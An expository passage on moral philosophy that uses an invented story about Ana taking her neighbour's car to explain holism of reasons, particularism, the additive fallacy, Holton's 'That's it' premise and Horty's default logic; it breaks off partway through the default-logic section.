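# How omitted details and an agent's reasons change moral judgements of a story

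## What can one added detail do to a moral verdict?

Philosophers and psychologists often study moral judgement with very short stories, which psychologists call vignettes. A vignette describes in a few sentences what somebody did, and readers judge whether the act was wrong or permissible, or whether the person deserves blame. Adding one fact can reverse the verdict even though every earlier sentence stays true. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, Malle (2021) describes an onlooker who sees one person shove another to the ground. The onlooker may judge the shove bad almost at once, then drop that judgement on learning that it was meant to save the person who fell.

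Moral philosophers use such reversals to test principles, and psychologists use them to find out what people's judgements depend on. Computer scientists have recently begun to check whether language models change their answers in the same cases. All three groups need an account of which details matter, where a detail is a single fact that a version of the story may state or omit.

Take an invented story of one sentence: Ana takes her neighbour's car without asking. Most readers will call that wrong, though not gravely so.

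If we add that Ana's child is bleeding and no ambulance can come, taking the car seems permissible, and many people would say she ought to take it. The neighbour still owns the car and has not agreed to lend it. This still counts against taking it, which is why Ana should return it with an explanation and an offer to clean the seats. But the child's need counts for more, so the added detail changes the verdict by giving Ana a reason for taking the car, without changing the act itself.

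If we instead add to the bare sentence that the neighbour had told Ana to use the car whenever she liked, the act is again permissible, but for a different reason. No emergency has to outweigh the neighbour's objection, because the neighbour has none, and Ana owes nobody an explanation. She still did not ask, but she did not need to. The detail changes which act we are judging, from helping herself to someone's property to borrowing it on a standing offer.

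Suppose next that the child is bleeding because Ana wounded the child herself, to have an excuse for taking the car. Readers will condemn her far more harshly than in the bare story because of her aim, but that leaves open whether taking the car was wrong. Injuring the child was plainly wrong. Yet the child is now bleeding, no ambulance can come, and somebody has to drive, so it would be odd to tell Ana not to take the car. One can therefore hold that the drive is permissible, even required, while Ana deserves heavy blame for the plan it belongs to. One can also judge the plan as a whole and call all of it wrong, including taking the car.

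An added detail can also concern what Ana knew. Suppose she believed the child was badly hurt, but the red on the child's shirt was paint. The facts then gave her no reason to take the car. Most people would still excuse her, though less fully the more easily she could have found out.

Finally, suppose we add that the car is red. This changes no verdict, but only because of the rest of the story. If the neighbour owned two cars and had said "take the red one, never the blue one", the colour would settle whether Ana had permission. Many philosophers think that moral reasons in general work this way, so a feature that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against an act, in another. They call this view holism of reasons.

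### Reasons, intentions and motives

The variants involve several different things that people call "reasons" in everyday speech. A moral reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act. Ana has a moral reason to take the car because the child is bleeding, and a moral reason not to take it because it belongs to someone else. Neither reason settles by itself whether she ought to take the car, which depends on whether one outweighs the other or defeats it in some other way.

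An agent's reason is the consideration the person acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference between "normative" and "motivating" reasons with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it and may also be the minister's own reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The good reason for the tax still exists, but she has not acted on it. The Ana who wounded her child is in much the same position. The child's need is a moral reason to drive, but she acted because the injury would get her the use of the car.

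An agent's reason can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a falsehood a reason or only an apparent one. For judging Ana and the paint, it is more useful to distinguish two readings of "ought". The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which a person comes home and flips a light switch that, by a coincidence nobody could foresee, will badly burn a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person ought not to flip the switch, but given what they know, there is nothing against it. Similarly, Ana ought to leave the car alone given the facts, but may take it given her beliefs. The reading tied to what someone knows or believes bears more closely on culpability, so a reader can consistently say that Ana should not have taken the car and that she deserves no blame for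 taking it.

An intention is what the agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention lists three uses of the word: a plan for the future, the doing of something intentionally, and the intention *with which* someone acts. The third is usually the relevant one for judging a story. In the version where Ana wounds her child, she intends the injury as a means and the use of the car as an end. She foresees some wear on the neighbour's tyres but does not aim at it.

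A motive is the desire or concern that moves someone to pursue an aim. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), observed that people do not usually distinguish sharply between motive and intention, but that "motive" is the wider notion. Ana may drive to the hospital out of love for the child or out of dread of what her sister will say if she does not, but her intention is the same in both cases. A motive also differs from an agent's reason. Jealousy moves Othello, but the consideration he acts on is Desdemona's supposed infidelity.

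Whether an act is permissible does not settle how good or blameworthy the agent is. People judge the act and the agent separately at least some of the time. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which participants thought it right to kill one person to save others but still thought badly of the character of someone who *wanted* to do the killing. Philosophers dispute whether an intention can ever make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

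### Four kinds of verdict

Researchers have measured "moral judgement" by asking how bad an act is, whether it is permissible, whether it is wrong, what the agent should do and how much blame the agent deserves. Malle argues that these questions do not all measure the same thing, and sorts the answers into four classes. The examples about Ana in the table are invented; the other columns follow his summary.

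| Class | Example | Typical object | Main information used | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "That's bad." | Anything at all | Behaviour, outcome | 300–600 ms |
| Norm judgement | "You may not take it." | An intentional act not yet performed | The action | Unknown |
| Wrongness judgement | "It was wrong to take it." | An intentional act already performed | The action, mental states | 800 ms |
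| Blame judgement | "She deserves blame for it." | A person, for an intentional act or for unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, causality, intentionality, mental states, preventability | 1,600 ms |

Malle describes some of these entries as speculative, and the times need careful interpretation. In the experiment he reports on the speed of wrongness judgements, people sorted single words, which is a much simpler task than reading about Ana and working out what she was trying to do.

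Judgements of permissibility are norm judgements. People mostly treat these as yes-or-no and use them to teach, warn or persuade before anyone has acted, so they seldom consider the agent's reasons. When people judge whether an act was wrong, they are judging something already done on purpose, and they consider why the person did it. In Malle's example, a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, unless he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. Similarly, a reader can accept the rule "you may not take other people's cars without asking" and still deny that Ana, with a bleeding child, did wrong.

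The evidence that people distinguish between "wrong" and "not permissible" is thin. Malle and colleagues tested the distinction with a trolley problem, in which a switch can divert a train from several people towards one. In one group, 65 per cent said throwing the switch was permissible. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent of a comparable group should have called it wrong, but 49 per cent did. Two other studies that Malle cites found nearly identical ratings whether the question used "wrong", "forbidden", "blameworthy" or a similar word. He replies that the studies that found no clear difference asked about acts already performed and used rating scales, both of which could blur the distinction, but he grants that nobody has run the full comparison.

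Blame differs from wrongness more clearly, because blame also depends on what happened afterwards. Suppose there was never an emergency and Ana took the car for an evening out. Then add that a cyclist shot out of a driveway while she was driving home carefully, and she hit him and broke his leg. This detail doesn't change her aims or beliefs when she took the car. One can therefore judge the taking just as wrong as before and still blame her more for the evening as a whole. Cushman (2008) found this pattern in *Crime and punishment*, where he compared the judgements directly. Judgements of wrongness and permissibility depended mainly on the agent's mental states, while blame and punishment depended on both mental states and the agent's causal link to the harm.

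Malle suggests that people apply the two verdicts to different things, asking how wrong an *act* was and how much blame a *person* deserves for what happened. He searched a billion-word corpus of American English and did not find the phrase "how wrong was what happened" once. Kupfer and colleagues stress that observers who learn of a severe harm also tend to conclude that the agent was careless, so part of the extra blame may come from a changed view of the agent's state of mind. Some of the effect of severity remains after researchers account for this, especially for punishment.

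Other details may change one class of moral judgement but not another. In one study that Malle reports, people judged a theft of clothing worth 1,000 dollars, committed by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's identity affected how *bad* they thought the theft was, but not how *wrong* they thought it was. However, Kupfer and colleagues cite two later studies in which people judged the same misdeed less wrong when a friend or relative had committed it. It is therefore unsettled whether who commits an act can affect how wrong people judge it to be.

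### The classical lists of circumstances

Aristotle made an early list of the details that matter in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, while asking when ignorance excuses. A person may be mistaken about who is acting, what they are doing, whom or what it concerns, what they are doing it with, what it is for, and how they are doing it (gently or hard, for instance). He left out where and when. In his examples, one man lets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked, and another kills someone with a drink meant to save him. Ignorance of such particulars makes an act involuntary and earns pardon if the person is sorry afterwards, but ignorance of the general rule does not. Ana can plead the paint on the shirt, but not ignorance that one should leave other people's cars alone.

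In *The Circumstances of Human Acts*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas used a longer list, taken from Cicero: who, what, where, by what means, why, in what manner, when. For Aquinas, a circumstance is something outside the substance of an act that still bears on it. The value of stolen goods is a circumstance of the theft, but the fact that they belong to someone else is not, because without it there would be no theft. *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, also in the *Summa*, separates circumstances that change the kind of wrong from those that only make it worse. Stealing from a sacred place adds sacrilege to the theft, while stealing a large amount only makes the theft worse, and the amount matters only if the goods belong to someone else. Similarly, keeping the car for a week is worse than keeping it for an hour if Ana had no permission,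 but makes little difference if the neighbour's offer was as open as it sounded. Aquinas set aside features that are wholly accidental to an act, as the colour of the car would be, because such features are endless.

Aquinas ranked "why" first, since the will aims at an end, and "what" second. He quotes Aristotle's remark that a man who steals to commit adultery is more an adulterer than a thief. By that reasoning, the Ana who wounds her child to take a car is more a car thief than an attacker of children, though few readers would describe her that way. Aquinas adds that the thieving adulterer commits two evils in one act, so the injury can still be counted in full. He also held that a single defect makes an act bad, so theft is still bad when it is committed to help the poor. Anyone who wants to clear Ana on these terms has to argue that the emergency changes what she is doing, not just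 that it gives her a kind purpose.

Modern vignettes rarely give all the circumstances of an act: who, what, where, when, how and why. Schein (2020), in *The Importance of Context in Moral Judgments*, notes that in ordinary life people know who did what, where and when, and can often infer why, whereas theorists often build on responses to cases that lack this context. A reader of "Ana takes her neighbour's car without asking" learns who did what, and a little about how, but not where, when or why.

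## How can the same feature count for one act and against another?

On an ordinary day, Ana's main reason to leave her neighbour's car alone is that it belongs to her neighbour. But if a river is rising towards the neighbour's garage and nobody can reach the neighbour, that same fact gives Ana a reason to drive the car up the hill. She would have no such reason to rescue an abandoned wreck.

Atomism about reasons is the view that a feature that is a reason for or against an act in one case counts the same way in every case, even when other features outweigh it. A simple utilitarian is an atomist, because they hold that pleasure always counts for an act and pain always counts against it. W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven kinds of basic duty, such as keeping promises and improving oneself, was also an atomist. He thought that circumstances could change how much a consideration weighs, but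 not whether it counts for or against an act.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy named the opposing view holism, and he defends it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*. He starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red look is a reason to believe the thing is blue. It then gives you no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even one that is outweighed. Reasons for action can reverse too. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against that very law. Dancy sees no grounds for expecting moral reasons to behave differently from other reasons.

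Particularists, the philosophers who build most on holism, also have moral cases, and *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) reports two. The pleasure an act would bring you is usually a reason to do it, but when Tyler tortures a cat for fun, his pleasure counts against the act. If I borrowed a book from you, that is usually a reason to return it to you, but it is no reason at all if you had stolen the book.

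Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it allows that some features in fact always count the same way. Dancy has conceded that a "privileged few" reasons may never vary, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain.

### The roles a fact can play

If a feature counts for one act and against another, some further difference between the cases must explain why. Dancy distinguishes several ways a further fact can do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates most of them with a funny remark. The remark's humour may be a reason to make it, but only if the audience will appreciate it, and perhaps not if it is also offensive. The humour is a stronger reason than usual if the mood is too sombre.

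The table sets out five roles. The example for the attenuator and all the examples about Ana are invented.

| Role | What the fact does | Example | In Ana's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourer | Counts for the act | I promised to do it | The child is bleeding |
| Enabler | Lets another fact count, without counting itself | Nobody forced me to promise | The car has petrol in it |
| Disabler | Stops another fact from counting | The person who lent me the book had stolen it | The neighbour had told Ana to use the car whenever she liked |
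| Intensifier | Makes another fact count for more | The mood is too sombre | No ambulance can come |
| Attenuator | Makes another fact count for less | The audience has heard the joke before | The neighbour is abroad and won't need the car for a month |

The child's bleeding is a reason to take this car only if there is petrol in the tank, though the petrol is not itself a reason to take someone's car. The neighbour's standing offer, by contrast, stops Ana's failure to ask from counting against her.

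A disabler is also called an undercutting defeater because it cancels a reason. The child's injury outweighs the neighbour's claim to her car without cancelling it, so it is a rebutting defeater of the conclusion that Ana should leave the car alone.

### The atomist's longer reasons

An atomist can accept all these cases but describe them differently. On this view, the reason in favour of an act is that it gives non-sadistic pleasure, not pleasure alone, and this reason always counts in favour. Tyler's enjoyment was sadistic, so the reason was absent from his case and did not turn into a reason against. Similarly, the reason to return a book is that I borrowed it from someone entitled to have it back.

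The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism lists Brad Hooker among several philosophers who treat what Dancy calls reasons, enablers and disablers as parts of one larger "whole" reason. If they are right, Dancy's distinctions only mark which part of the whole reason somebody happened to mention, not different kinds of moral contribution.

Dancy replies with the example of a promise. Suppose we say that the reason to do something is that I promised to do it. Someone objects that I might have promised to do something immoral, so we add that the act is not immoral. I might also have promised under duress, so we add that I did not. We can go on until nobody can think of another exception. But the absence of duress is not itself a reason to do what I promised. Dancy argues that the full description guarantees that there is a reason to act, and that the reason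 is still just that I promised. He also asks why a reason should need such a guarantee.

Whole reasons also fit badly with the reasons people act on. Ana drives off because her child is bleeding. It would be odd to say that her reason also includes the petrol, the missing ambulance and the absence of everything else that could have made the drive pointless. And if reasons include this much, two cases will seldom share the same one. But these are objections to what the atomist calls a reason. The two accounts need not differ in their verdict on any version of the story, since both can take the same facts into account.

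Some atomists claim only that a small core of reasons never varies. They say that other reasons vary because they derive from the core. Dancy illustrates this with his son Hugh, who expects to see him in London today. Hugh's expectation is sometimes a reason for Dancy to go and sometimes not, but it is a reason whenever Dancy has promised to go, because on this view promises always count. This reply easily explains the case of the flooded garage. Ana always has reason to respect what her neighbour would want, so the neighbour's ownership of the car counts against a joyride and in favour of a rescue.

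Roger Crisp holds that an act's being generous, honest or thoughtful always counts in its favour. Dancy answers that it might be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that this is no reason to do it when he is sweating from torturing someone. Crisp could deny that wiping the brow is considerate, but he would then need to explain what makes an act considerate without first judging whether it is worth doing.

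### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often try to isolate the importance of one feature by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels did this with killing and letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour no worse than Jones's and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

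Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that such "contrast arguments" assume, without saying so, that the status of an act is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its features (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). If each feature adds a fixed amount, changing one feature must make the same difference in every pair of cases, so a single pair is enough to measure that difference.

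Four cases with invented scores illustrate how this can fail. A score of 0 means nothing is wrong with the act. In the first case, someone kills a stranger who poses no threat. In the second, someone watches such a stranger drown when a rescue would be easy. In the third, someone kills an attacker to save her own life. In the fourth, someone leaves an attacker in a river because he would resume the attack if she pulled him out.

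| | Killing | Letting die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in self-defence | −10 | −4 | 6 |
| In self-defence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that killing adds a fixed amount *k*, letting die adds *l*, the absence of self-defence adds *n*, and self-defence adds *s*. The top row then requires *k* + *n* = −10 and *l* + *n* = −4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *k* − *l* = −6. The bottom row requires *k* + *s* = 0 and *l* + *s* = 0, which gives *k* − *l* = 0. Since *k* − *l* cannot be both −6 and 0, no fixed weights fit the table.

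Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude, as Rachels did, that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself, while someone who looked only at the top row would conclude that it always does. Kagan objects to Rachels that if we can find another pair of cases in which the killing seems far worse, the same style of argument proves that killing both is and is not worse in itself.

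Kagan also asks why we should add at all, when we might multiply or use some other function. Multiplication fits the table if killing scores −10 and letting die scores −4, and we multiply each by 1 without self-defence and by 0 with it. This keeps the reasons fixed and changes how they combine. Addition also fits if self-defence changes the reasons themselves, disabling those against killing and letting die so that each drops to 0, and we then add up whatever reasons remain. We can't tell from the four scores which description is correct.

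Addition can also hold in another form. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, considers a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Happiness then raises the value in one case and lowers it in the other. Brown replies that this refutes only a naive version of addition, on which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. That version fails anyway, because "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so the value of X would have to be twice itself, which is only possible if everything has a value of zero.

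Brown's repaired rule avoids counting anything twice by adding the value of X to the value of "either not X, or Y", which is the most Y can contribute without overlapping with X. The rule is compatible with the view about happiness and virtue. In fact, Brown argues that almost any way of valuing complete cases has an additive counterpart that agrees with it about those cases.

We can do something similar for the table by making the features more specific. If we give −10 to "killing outside self-defence", −4 to "letting die outside self-defence" and 0 to anything done in self-defence, the sums are right, but killing as such no longer has a weight of its own. This is the atomist's longer reason written as arithmetic. Schwarz's *Is value additive?* also defends addition, starting from the assumption that there are ultimate bearers of value, such as being free from pain. So Kagan's argument shows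 that we cannot measure a feature such as "killing" in one pair of stories and apply the result to the next, but it does not rule out addition altogether.

### From holism to particularism

Particularists go further than holism, and the boldest of them hold that there are no defensible moral principles. Dancy thinks the strongest version that can be defended is more cautious, and says that there may be some principles but moral thought does not depend on having them. The main argument for particularism starts from holism. A moral principle seems to be a claim that some feature always makes an act better, or always makes it worse. If the same feature can count for one act and against another, the argument goes, such principles will be false.

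Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge object that a principle can mention the disablers. An example is "that an act gives pleasure counts in its favour, unless the pleasure is malicious, in which case it counts for nothing". Under this principle, pleasure counts in favour of some acts and not others, as holists claim, yet the principle has no exceptions. McKeever and Ridge suggest that Kant, one of the most famous defenders of principles, thought about happiness in much this way, which would make him a holist. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happier counts in its favour if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, and otherwise counts for nothing.

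Dancy replies that holism would still make any true principles "cosmic accidents", and that moral philosophy should hardly be a search for those. McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good *is* being non-malicious pleasure, then a principle connecting the two is no more an accident than a definition is. So whether there are moral principles depends on questions that holism leaves open, and holism alone doesn't establish particularism. Holism rules out principles on which a feature always counts the same way, but it allows principles that specify when the feature counts for an act and when it counts against.

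Philosophers still disagree about how people judge new cases. McKeever and Ridge argue that someone who does this reliably must be responding to a limited number of considerations, whose enablers and defeaters are also limited in number and work in regular ways. Dancy compares moral competence with knowing the word "and". English speakers understand "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?", and he doubts that these uses share any core meaning. An experienced judge knows the range of differences cruelty can make, just as speakers know the range of things "and" can do. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because people can also hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Generalists, who think moral thought depends on principles, take this as a sign that fluent judgement may rest on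 principles the judge cannot put into words.

Berker objects that particularists allow so much variation that they lose the idea of a reason. He separates two steps. First, the ordinary facts of a case determine what reasons there are, and then those reasons combine to determine whether the act is right or wrong. Particularists hold that the first step varies with context, a view called holism. But they also deny that any finite formula, whether addition or something more complicated, describes how the reasons combine.

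Berker compares this with gravity. In Newton's physics, one body pulls another with a force that depends only on their masses and positions, and the separate forces add up to a total. If the pull between two bodies could vanish or reverse depending on what else was nearby, and no formula gave the total, it would be hard to explain what it meant for one body to pull on another.

The same problem arises for reasons. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the strengths of two reasons, positive if they count for an act and negative if they count against it. If the total is *r*₁ + *r*₂, a reason against the act always lowers the total. The same is true of *r*₁³ + *r*₂, because the cube of a negative number is negative. But if the total is *r*₁² + *r*₂ and *r*₁ is −3, the first reason adds 9 to the total even though it counts against the act. If the total is *r*₁ × *r*₂, whether one reason raises or lowers it depends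 on the sign of the other. Someone who says that no finite formula exists has little basis for assuming that, under the true function, reasons for an act always raise the total and reasons against it always lower it, and so little basis for saying that a reason "counts in favour".

Dancy rejects two ways of testing what a reason contributes. The first is to imagine the reason on its own. He compares this to measuring what one footballer contributed to his team's win by asking what would have happened with no other players on the pitch. The second is to remove the feature and check whether the case for the act gets weaker. That test can fail because helping someone may be good partly because she is your friend, even if helping a stranger in the same way might be better still.

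Dancy had also argued that counting in favour of an act is different from making it right. People sometimes think "there is this reason for jumping; so I'll jump", without first judging what they ought to do. Berker grants the distinction for the sake of argument but replies that it doesn't help, because the correct act to choose still depends on how the reasons combine.

Berker's objection applies only to those who deny regularity at both steps. A holist can accept that reasons add up once the context has fixed what they are, and Ana's story requires no more than that. But as Berker points out, the holist must then admit that there are true principles about how reasons combine, and most particularists distrust that kind of theory.

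### Weight and undercutting

Schroeder, in *holism, weight, and undercutting*, accepts the particularists' cases but explains them without giving up general principles. His main example comes from the theory of knowledge. You see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and run off. This is a good reason to believe that Tom stole a book. But many philosophers have judged that if Tom has an identical twin, Tim, what you saw is no reason at all to believe that Tom did it.

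Schroeder adds a third identical brother, Tam. If you still conclude that Tom is the thief, you are reasoning worse than if there were only one twin to worry about. Schroeder argues that Tim must therefore have only weakened your reason to believe Tom is the thief, since otherwise there would have been nothing left for Tam to weaken. A disabler may just be an extreme attenuator. We say that there is "no reason" because we are seldom interested in very weak reasons, and mentioning one implies that it is worth considering.

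This also explains why reasons seem to depend on everything else in a case. To know that a reason has its full weight, you have to rule out every fact that might weaken it, just as you have to rule out a black swan anywhere in the world to know that all swans are white. The weight of a reason is therefore a general fact. General facts always depend on the whole situation, but that doesn't make them mysterious or impossible to explain with a theory.

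The account fits some cases better than others. Tom could have any number of identical brothers, so it is easy to imagine his guilt becoming less and less certain. It is harder to believe that borrowing a stolen book from a thief still gives me some tiny reason to return it to him. Weakening alone also cannot explain a reversal like that of Tyler's pleasure, because a reason that shrinks towards nothing doesn't become a reason on the other side. A holist like Dancy therefore needs more than attenuators to explain such cases.

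Schroeder's account is most useful when one added detail cancels another. Suppose Tom's mother says that Tim is in Thailand all week. What you saw then regains its weight as evidence that Tom steals books, though her statement alone is no evidence that he does. If she is a notorious liar, the doubt returns. Schroeder's explanation is that a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it when deciding what to do or believe. That depends on further reasons, which have weights of their own. The regress stops because eventually there are no further reasons to consider, and any reason outweighs the absence of reasons.

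In Ana's story, too, each added detail can reverse the judgement. Ana borrowed her neighbour's car without asking, but that is no objection if the neighbour had a standing offer to lend it to her. The objection returns if the neighbour left a note on the windscreen that morning withdrawing the offer. But if the neighbour wrote the note for her nephew, who also borrows the car, the offer to Ana still stands and she did not need to ask.

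## How can a moral principle hold if its exceptions cannot be listed?

Suppose someone argues that Ana acted wrongly because she took her neighbour's car without asking, and taking a neighbour's car without asking is wrong. When we hear about the bleeding child, we drop the conclusion, although Ana still took the car without asking. The principle now looks false. We can add "unless there is an emergency", but the neighbour's standing offer is another exception, and the note withdrawing the offer is an exception to that exception.

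In "Principles and Particularisms", his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), the philosopher Richard Holton uses the name "supersession argument" for the idea that however carefully we amend a principle, we can always think of a further fact that would reverse its verdict. If that is right, no finite set of principles gives the correct verdict on every act. Holism alone does not show this, since a few principles could still specify when each feature counts for an act and when it counts against. Holton points out that the argument also needs the claim that there is no end to the morally relevant considerations.

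### Monotonic and non-monotonic inference

In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Adding a premise cannot change this, because the original premises still guarantee the conclusion. Logicians call such inference monotonic. If a principle and the fact that Ana took the car together entail that she acted wrongly, they still entail it after we add the child, the offer and the other details. Anyone who drops the conclusion must therefore reject one of the original premises or deny that the argument was valid.

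In non-monotonic inference, adding a premise can remove the support for a conclusion. In the standard example, we are told only that Tweety is a bird, and we conclude that Tweety can fly. When we are then told that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion without doubting that Tweety is a bird.

*The Logic of Reasons* (2018) describes two formal systems, one of which is the philosopher John Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning. Pollock distinguished two ways a new fact can remove support for a conclusion. The child's injury is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to conclude that Ana did not act wrongly. The standing offer is an undercutting defeater, because it only stops her taking the car without asking from being a reason to conclude that she did.

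### Holton's "That's it" premise

Holton keeps ordinary deduction and adds a premise. Applied to Ana, his form of argument is:

1. Ana took her neighbour's car without asking.
2. If someone takes a neighbour's car without asking, and that's it, they act wrongly.
3. That's it.
4. So Ana acted wrongly.

"That's it" means that no other true moral principle, together with true non-moral facts, supersedes the principle and facts in this argument. One principle and its facts supersede another if they are more specific and lead to an incompatible verdict. They are more specific if every act that fits the new description also fits the old one, but not the other way round. In Holton's example, "if something is a killing, you shouldn't do it" gives way to "if something is a killing and done in self-defence, you may do it", but only when the killing really was in self-defence.

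An omitted detail can therefore make line 3 false while line 2 remains true. If Ana's child was bleeding, a more specific principle about emergencies applies. The argument is still valid, since its conclusion would be true if all its premises were. The child is not a counterexample to the principle in line 2, because that principle covers only acts with no superseding facts, and Ana's act had one. The mistake was to believe that the one-sentence story contained everything relevant.

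This lets Holton hold both that no single finite set of principles entails every true moral verdict and that each true verdict follows from some finite set of true principles and the non-moral facts. These claims are compatible because different verdicts can follow from different sets of principles. Holton calls the combination principled particularism and compares it with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms entails all the truths of arithmetic, but any particular truth can still be proved from some set of axioms.

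Theories with a single principle also need a premise like "That's it". A utilitarian can tell which act is best from a list of the pleasures and pains each act would cause only if the list is complete and includes every available act. We seldom notice this assumption because phrases such as "total utility" already contain it.

Court judgments are another example. A judgment gives rules from which a verdict is supposed to follow, but a later court can reach a different verdict by "distinguishing" its own case, which means pointing to a fact that the earlier case lacked. Holton suggests that the later court usually denies "That's it" and leaves the earlier rule in place. He reads the maxim that the exception proves the rule in the same way, because calling something an exception implies that the rule holds elsewhere.

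### Other ways to qualify a principle

Ross avoided exceptions by weakening what a principle claims. His prima facie duties are principles about what counts for or against an act. Väyrynen, in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, calls these contributory principles and distinguishes them from overall principles, which are about what one ought to do. If Ana has a prima facie duty not to take other people's things, an emergency outweighs the duty but is not an exception to it. The duty remains in force and can leave behind a further duty to apologise or compensate. This account fits the emergency well but not the standing offer, which leaves Ana with nothing to apologise for. Ross also thought that no exceptionless principles determine which duty takes priority when duties conflict, so his principles alone do not settle what Ana ought to do.

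Another approach is to build an "unless" clause into the principle, which philosophers call a hedge. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen aims to show how principles can explain particular verdicts, such as why Anna ought to help Adam, who is very badly off. A hedge can describe the exceptions in general terms instead of listing them. An invented example is "taking people's things without asking is wrong unless the reason asking normally matters is absent". This hedge covers the standing offer without mentioning it, but to apply it we have to know why asking matters. In *Moral Principles*, Knoks builds separate logical models of hedged and contributory principles, and a third that mixes them. Mixing them seems sensible for a story in which the offer removes an objection and the emergency outweighs one.

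Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat moral principles as true generalisations that hold under privileged, or normal, conditions. Lying is wrong in those conditions, but conditions are abnormal when a murderer at the door asks where your friend is hiding, or when you are playing a game in which bluffing is part of the fun. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, their account allows more kinds of exception than Holton's. The rule against lying has no point during the game, so no weightier principle has to override it.

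"Normal" can't just mean "usual". If everyone in Ana's street had given everyone else a standing offer, taking something without asking would usually be harmless, but we would still explain why by pointing to the offers. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues more generally that normality in this sense implies no definite frequency. How often a principle's exceptions occur depends on how the world happens to be.

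Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to generics, which are sentences such as "mosquitoes have wings" and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus". People accept both, although nearly all mosquitoes have wings and far fewer carry the virus. Similarly, "pleasure is good" might have fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong".

Particularists have a special reason to want some features to matter by default. If any fact could be a reason in a suitable context, a shoelace's colour and a child's pain seem to have the same moral standing until we know more. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most attempts to distinguish default reasons from others are implausible or fail to solve this problem, and that it is better to deny that every fact can be a reason.

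### The car in Horty's default logic

A logic can also make the inference itself non-monotonic. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter created default logic, and Horty (2012), in the book *Reasons as Defaults*, develops it into a theory of how reasons support conclusions. A default is a rule that takes us from a premise to a conclusion unless something stops it. Ana's story needs four:

- δ₁: if Ana took the car without asking, she acted wrongly.
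- δ₂: if there was an emergency, she did not act wrongly.
- δ₃: if the neighbour had made a standing offer, δ₁ is out.
- δ₄: if the neighbour had withdrawn the offer, δ₃ is out.

We also stipulate that δ₂ is stronger than δ₁. We invented these rules, but δ₁, δ₃ and δ₄ have the same structure as an example in Horty's lecture slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, where one drug makes everything look red and a second drug is an antidote to the first.

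A scenario is a set of defaults that a reasoner might rely on. To test a scenario, we combine the facts with the conclusions of its defaults and see what we can derive. A default is excluded if we can derive that it is out. It is triggered if we can derive its premise and it isn't excluded. It is conflicted if we can derive the opposite of its conclusion, and defeated if a stronger triggered default has a contrary conclusion. A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The scenario is stable if it consists of exactly its binding defaults. Horty also rules out circular support, because otherwise the default "if *A*, then *A*" could establish *A* from nothing, but none of our four defaults is circular.

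For each set of facts in the table, exactly one scenario is stable.

| Facts | Triggered | Excluded | Conflicted | Defeated | Stable scenario | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking | δ₁ | None | δ₂ | None | {δ₁} | Wrong |
| Taking, emergency | δ₁, δ₂ | None | δ₁ | δ₁ | {δ₂} | Not wrong |
| Taking, offer | δ₃ | δ₁ | None | None | {δ₃} | Neither |
| Taking, offer, withdrawal | δ₁, δ₄ | δ₃ | δ₂ | None | {δ₁, δ₄} | Wrong |

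When we know only that Ana took the car, δ₁ is triggered and nothing opposes it. (The table lists δ₂ as conflicted because its conclusion contradicts "wrong", but without an emergency δ₂ has no effect.)

When we learn of the emergency, δ₁ and δ₂ are both triggered. They have contrary conclusions, and δ₂ is stronger, so it defeats δ₁. We could not rely on δ₁, because the scenario {δ₁} contains a defeated default and is therefore unstable.

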